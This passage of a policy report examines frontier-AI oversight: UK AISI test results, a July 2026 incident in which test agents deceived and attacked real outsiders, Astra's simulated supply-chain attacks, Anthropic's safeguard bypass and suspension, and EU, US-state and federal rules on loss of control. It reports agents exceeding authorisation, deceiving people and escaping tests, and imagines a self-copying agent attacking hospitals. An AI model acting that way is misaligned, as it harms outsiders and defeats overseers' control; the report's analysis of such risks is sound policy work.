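That is a steep rise, but the scores are for separate parts of self-replication, tested in simplified settings. A model that can do most of them may still fail at one that replication requires. In the original study, AISI's researchers judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

AISI found more alarming evidence by accident in July 2026, when it compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several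 people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos runs went wrong, but this is not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI also made mistakes. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents did the same things even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not determine whether the agents knew their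 targets were real.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, and none seems to have had any goal except finishing its task. Stix and colleagues would call this a deviation, harmful but fairly easy to contain. Still, it supports one step in the general argument about loss of control, because some of the agents deceived people in pursuit of an ordinary goal without being told to. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving this way towards a real person.

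The episode was also a failure by the testers. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring, because it was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. It then shut everything down within about an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and said it intended to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is introducing live monitoring. It ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access.

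AISI then examined the same behaviour in simulations, where no outsider could be hurt, by testing whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI reported that Astra did so more often than OpenAI's previous models.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports this alongside a different simulation, apparently OpenAI's own, in which Astra looked safer than its predecessor, Sol. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better overall but worse in one kind of situation. A government relying on OpenAI's figures alone would have seen only the improvement. OpenAI cautioned, in a note added to its published safety report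 on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

AISI published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Both of the year's most worrying Astra results became public after the model concerned had gone on sale.

### Did dropping "safety" narrow the work?

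When ministers renamed the British institute in 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Some people took the change to mean that Britain was giving up on the larger dangers of AI in favour of conventional national security.

AISI's publications since the renaming don't support that reading. Within three months, it had published an approach to loss of control, a paper on evaluating control measures, and RepliBench. It has since examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, whether they hide their abilities in tests, and whether AI will become harder to oversee as it improves. In October 2026 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 went so far beyond its task.

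The institute also funds outside research on the problem. Its Alignment Project had over £27 million and 60 projects across eight countries by February 2026, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Explaining the project's purpose, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", as Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit. About £5.6 million comes from OpenAI. That money funds research rather than evaluations, but a government tester should be uneasy about depending on a company it tests for even part of a programme.

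Some of AISI's work has moved towards crime, with studies of fraud and AI-made child sexual abuse material. It still studies social questions, and has published research on political persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users and productivity at work. The titles and summaries on its blog rarely mention bias or discrimination, but that was also true before the renaming. The new name seems to have changed very little about its work on existential risk.

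The American case is less clear. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with a stronger emphasis on American competitiveness and national security. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The later test fits a narrower interest in security and foreign rivals, but a few joint tests are not enough to judge the whole centre.

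### The institutes compared

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, often set up with British help. The bodies differ widely in purpose, and a few are closer to research networks than to testing laboratories. In the table, the figures for bodies other than AISI are early and may have changed. A dash means that no figure or test is given here, though one may exist.

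| Body | Host and starting year | Main task | Budget and staff | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Science department, 2023 | Test frontier models, research remedies, advise ministers | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Named models from several companies, some before release |
| US CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2023 | Standards and voluntary testing, with a focus on national security | Up to $10m in fiscal year 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, Kimi K3 in 2026, all with AISI |
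| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024 | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by evaluating them | Over 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing universities and laboratories, 2025 | Link Chinese researchers and represent them abroad | — | Members publish their own |
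| Japan AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency, 2024 | Develop evaluation methods and guidance | — | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 |
| South Korea AISI | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, 2024 | Evaluate AI risks and research safety policy | — | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 |
| Singapore AISI | Nanyang Technological University, 2024 | Research testing and safe deployment | — | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 |
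| Canadian AISI | Federal innovation department, 2024 | Fund and carry out safety research | C$50m over five years | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 |
| India AISI | IndiaAI Mission, 2025 | Coordinate research at partner institutions | — | — |
| Australian AISI | Federal industry department, 2026 | Assess advanced AI and advise government | A$29.9m announced at its creation | — |

The joint exercise of 2025 tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, committed fraud or created cyber security threats. Such tests are useful for assessing a product, but they are not closely related to loss of control. The EU's AI Office is unusual because its evaluations are backed by law, while AISI has published far more about what frontier models can do. No body in the table clearly has both AISI's technical depth and the power to insist on access.

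Smaller countries may not need to build a full testing programme themselves. The institutes already compare methods through an international network, and Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with AISI. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other governments. But a country that relies on British results is also limited by Britain's access to models, and it may hear about a dangerous model only after the company has released it.

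## Laws that bind AI developers to manage catastrophic risk

A few legislatures have imposed legal duties on AI developers, whereas Britain's institute can examine a model only if the developer agrees to hand it over. The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of these laws, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower ones that closely resemble one another. The laws require companies to look for extreme dangers, write down how they will manage them, and tell officials when something goes badly wrong, but they don't limit how capable a model may be.

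### The common design

Each law covers only a few companies, usually those that train a model using more than a set amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Under the American laws, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

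Training compute is a crude proxy for danger because, as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. A new model below a compute threshold may therefore become as dangerous as an older one above it. California's legislature acknowledged in its statute that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 2027 a state department must recommend updated definitions every year, but it cannot change them itself. The EU's rule is more flexible. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold, and can amend the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament.

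A developer covered by these laws must produce a safety framework that explains which dangers it tests for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. It must also carry out the assessments and report serious incidents. A regulator can fine the developer if it doesn't.

Developers write many of the commitments they must follow. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for companies' safety plans. There is a reasonable case for this, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe. If a legislature wrote today's best practice into law, companies might have to keep following it after researchers had found something better. The drawback is that a company with an undemanding framework will find it easier to comply than one that has promised a lot.

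### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI in products ranging from hiring software to toys. A short chapter deals with general-purpose models, and that chapter's strictest rules apply only to models with systemic risk. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk must be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health, safety or "the society as a whole". The definition does not mention human extinction, but extinction would meet it.

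Developers of these models must notify the Commission when they know they are building one. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, these include risks from developing, selling or using the model. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack.

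The Act doesn't specify how to do this, so most companies follow the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. Loss of control is among the risks the code singles out, so developers who sign agree to assess whether their models could escape human control, and must be able to show the Commission how they assessed this.

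The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

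The European Commission has far more power to examine models than the British institute has. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the inspectors do, which should make it harder for the company to learn what the tests contain. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation if they are independent of the company.

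The Commission can also act against a model. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, it may request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The word "request" is misleading, because a company that refuses can face a fine. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The figure of 7% that appears in some news reports is the AI Act's overall maximum and does not apply here.)

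The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before completing a full investigation where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These can include keeping a model off the market if an initial review of the evidence suggests that the company has broken the Act. The company would probably argue that a procedural regulation cannot create so strong a power when the Act itself provides only for requests, and a court might have to settle the question.

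### What the EU has enforced

The Commission had an early opportunity to use its new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They reported the incidents before the Commission could fine them, but the Commission then had to rely on what they chose to tell it.

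The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Some accounts give 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Many of the questions had little to do with catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned copyright and summaries of training data, and went to companies that had not published them. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, adds that companies with systemic-risk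 models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called a meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October about the break-ins. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent questions about them to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. A request for information comes before formal proceedings and may lead to none, though several outlets called it an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

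The Act may not cover the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest its reach, and they have a serious argument. The break-ins happened during tests, and the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the software company Hugging Face.

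The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the wording. A model that escapes has affected the market, but nobody has placed it on the market. The Commission can reply that developers must also reduce risks arising from development, a duty that would mean little if the Act did not apply before launch. Whether it does matters a great deal for existential risk, because a developer could lose control of a very capable system before putting it on sale.

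The AI Office may also have too few staff. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July the Commission announced 38 more to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Even if all 38 work on safety, the office would have fewer safety staff than the British institute has technical staff, and many more companies to watch.

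Virkkunen seems unconvinced by industry figures' warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. When asked about them, she suggested that they could be part of the marketing, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. But she added that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market. She said the risks are now mainly in cyber security, and that biological weapons are a more serious worry for the future.

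### California's SB 53

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It has applied since 1 January 2026. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

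SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
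- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last item brings loss of control into American law, although the threshold of 50 casualties is far below extinction. A developer that prepares properly for a disaster of that size will also be partly prepared for extinction, but it need not prepare further, because the law treats all outcomes above the threshold alike.

Developers earning over $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they found and say how far outsiders took part in the assessment. They may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

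California's law also covers what companies do with models they haven't released, and is clearer on this than the EU's. A company's framework has to address the possibility that a model used internally gets around its overseers. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

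SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, an incident counts only if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold, or if the model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in one of the most serious incidents involving AI agents so far. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53 unless the deception clause applied.

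The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, so published promises are now enforceable. For a company that earns billions, the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois

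New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. It also reduced the number of companies with the heaviest duties by using revenue instead of computing power to define them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

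New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, giving developers 72 hours after learning of one, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. As a financial regulator, the department has experience supervising large, well-advised companies, which an emergency service usually lacks.

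Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. This requirement is new in American law and addresses the biggest weakness of the California model, where officials mostly see what the company has decided to write. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and a compliance audit can show that the company kept its promises even if those promises were inadequate.

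Illinois's frontier AI law starts on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will have to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

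### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government could still undo these state laws. Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

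Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. This is a fair complaint about AI regulation in general, since state laws on hiring, health care and chatbots differ a good deal, but it is a weaker one about frontier safety laws. Pozza, Scott and White call the New York law "another unique state standard", but their main example is its reporting deadline, and a company that reports everything within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to be a national standard in practice.

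The states have also prepared for a federal law. California may let a developer follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, and New York has a similar provision. A weaker federal law that overrides the states' laws is the greater danger. SB 53, the country's first frontier safety law, provides that it will not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so it could lose its effect without California's legislature voting to repeal it.

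### South Korea, Japan, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the Asian law most similar to these. It requires developers of models above a compute threshold, set by the government at 10^26 operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry, which can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a large company, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

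Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI research and use, and it has no penalties. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies, which have a general duty to cooperate. The law is formally binding on this report's scale, but for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model, it is little stronger than a stated commitment.

China has more control over AI releases than any American state. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this allows officials to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. But the assessment mostly covers the chatbot's output, such as whether its answers contradict official values, discriminate or infringe someone's rights. The 2023 rules also exempt systems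 that a company develops but does not offer to the public. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks. The Chinese texts that directly address losing control of AI are still non-binding.

Britain has no law requiring AI developers to manage catastrophic risk. Ministers promised binding rules in 2024 but have not yet produced them. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers organisations that attackers might target, such as providers of essential services. It would help a hospital withstand an attack by an AI agent, but would not require the agent's developer to prevent one.

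### One incident under each law

An invented case shows what the laws would require. An American company had worldwide revenue of $2 billion last year. It trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the EU, all fifty American states, South Korea, Japan and Britain, but not in China. In March 2028, when all the Illinois duties will apply, staff are using the model for internal research. An agent running on the model copies itself to rented servers and breaks into hospital networks in Lyon and Chicago. A patient dies in each city. When the company finds out, the copy is still running, so more people could die.

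| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 10 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | $60 million (3% of turnover) |
| California SB 53 | A suitable public authority; then the Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours; then 15 days | $1 million per violation |
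| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 24 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry, as part of the company's general safety filings | None specific to an incident | About $20,000, for ignoring an order to correct a breach |
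| Japan's AI law | Nobody | None | None |
| Britain | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier AI | None | None |

The company would have to tell someone in the United States within a day, which is quick enough to be useful. In Illinois, the report would go straight to emergency management officials. The European deadlines seem too long by comparison. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. However, the Act also requires companies to report without undue delay, which should in practice mean reporting sooner if a copy of the model is still running.

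The penalties vary much more than the deadlines. If the company hid the incident from all three states and had no earlier violations, the maximum fines for one failure in each state would total $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. The EU could fine it twenty times as much. These fines are for breaking reporting rules, not for the deaths, and the patients' families could still sue under ordinary law.

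Reporting deadlines also cannot help with an escape that the developer has not discovered. Even AISI, which specialises in this problem, took three days to find out that its test agents had attacked outsiders in July 2026.

Now suppose that both patients survive unharmed. In California, the company would probably no longer have to report the escape unless the agent had deceived it to get out, even though the agent would have shown the same ability to escape, copy itself and attack a hospital. In the EU, a company that signed the code would still have to report it, because the code also covers serious security breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. Governments that want to prevent an irreversible loss of control need to know about those that end without harm, because after an irreversible one it would be too late to learn. The narrow definition of an incident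 is therefore a worse flaw in California's law than its small fines, and a simple amendment could fix it.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models prohibit building superintelligence or training a model above some level of ability. Under both, a company may try to build a system far more capable than any human, as long as it assesses the risks, takes steps to reduce them and files the required documents. The EU does ban certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly.

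EU officials have the strongest power over a release, since they can keep a model off the market or have it withdrawn. But they cannot use this power just because a model seems dangerous. An interim order requires some evidence that the company has broken the AI Act, and a developer that has assessed a danger honestly and taken the agreed precautions may not have broken it. Withdrawal also does little once thousands of people have copied an open model. In California, the Attorney General can seek only financial penalties for violations of SB 53's frontier rules. The only injunctions the law provides for are those that protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

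None of these laws gives officials an explicit power to halt a training run. The EU's power to make developers reduce risk might come close in some cases, but the exemption for research makes that doubtful, and the Commission has said it won't apply the rules to testing. The laws also barely cover governments' own use of AI. SB 53 excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes.

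A company could also keep its most capable model off the market and use it only to speed up its own research. The EU's powers to withdraw models from the market would then not apply. In California, the company would send the state's emergency office its own summary of the risks about every three months.

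## United States federal action: executive orders, a halted release and a voluntary accord

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build most of the world's frontier models. California can fine them and the EU can keep their products off its market, but the US government can restrict whom they serve anywhere in the world, sometimes without a new law. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer.

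The US federal government has mostly acted through executive orders, in which a president tells federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already granted. An order can take effect on the day the president signs it, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

### The 2023 reporting rule and its repeal

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences) had to report its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and its safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade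 human control through deception.

The order let officials read the reports but gave them no power to stop a training run or a release based on them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but never completed it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful".

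Trump set out his own policy in July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal measures, most of them meant to speed up the development and use of AI. A few concern frontier risk. The plan directs the federal testing centre to evaluate frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It also proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling frontier systems, led by the military research agency DARPA. According to the plan, researchers poorly understand how these systems work, and armed forces cannot easily rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan does not treat human extinction, or a system's escape from its developer, as a danger to prepare for, and it places no duty on companies.

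Legislators did not press the point much either. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office and an architect of the plan, testified about it to a House subcommittee in January 2026. In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2026) identified the hearing's key moments as disputes over state AI laws, foreign regulation, government stakes in technology companies and sexual images made with xAI's chatbot.

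### A month's early access, if the company agrees

By spring 2026 officials had become much more worried about AI that could find and exploit software flaws. They drafted an order asking companies for access to advanced models 90 days before publication. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the release of a stricter version in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. The order he signed on 2 June asks for access a month before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

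Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a procedure for reviewing advanced AI models. They were to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies. A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. The order also covers defending federal networks, prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and creating a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found software flaws.

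All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Hacking is the only dangerous ability it covers, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research, or at deceiving its overseers, would not meet the definition. The 30 days relate to release outside the company, so a developer could take part fully and still use a new model internally for months before any official examined it.

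### How two models went offline

Ten days after Trump signed that disclaimer about licences, his administration imposed a licence requirement under a different law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular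 frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to phrase requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

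Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did little to stop foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look small, and outsiders have little information from the government to compare with its account. But the company also reports that researchers at the federal testing centre examined its safeguards, before and after the fix, and agreed that they were extremely strong. The Commerce Department could easily have contradicted a false claim about that.

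The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a different sense of the word from the one researchers use (Bove, 2026).

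Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious safeguard failures quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for official testing. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic is likely to take them seriously after losing its main product for 18 days. Other developers presumably also saw a reason to take such promises seriously.

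In its statement, Anthropic objected to this use of government power to block a release, but not to the government having a power to block unsafe releases. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such technique. It asked for a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

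### A power with a doubtful legal basis

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, used an "is informed" requirement, a way for the Commerce Department to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how the department used both provisions cited in the letter. One concerns military-intelligence users linked to a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners everywhere. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, but it doesn't establish that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

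The second question is difficult. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the model's weights or source code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules already exempt compiled software, which a determined engineer can also take apart and copy. The department's case is much stronger for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since that access probably is a release of the technology.

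The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, so the courts may never rule on the order, and officials could try the same method again.

Even if using export rules this way is lawful, they are poorly suited to addressing loss of control. Export rules determine which foreigners can receive a technology. They could disrupt a laboratory with many foreign staff, but American employees could keep training the model and running it inside the company. Still, the June order showed that the federal government can act against a model within three days of its release, faster than any procedure in the state laws or the EU's AI Act has yet worked.

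### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement, on 29 September. It was the administration's most direct response to the July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Six executives signed with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

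IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
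- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first promise matters most for existential risk. It applies during training, before a model goes on sale, and it covers what a model does against its developer's wishes as well as what a criminal might do with it. Neither is true of the order Trump signed in June. If the companies kept this promise well, they would have a better chance of noticing early that a system was slipping out of control.

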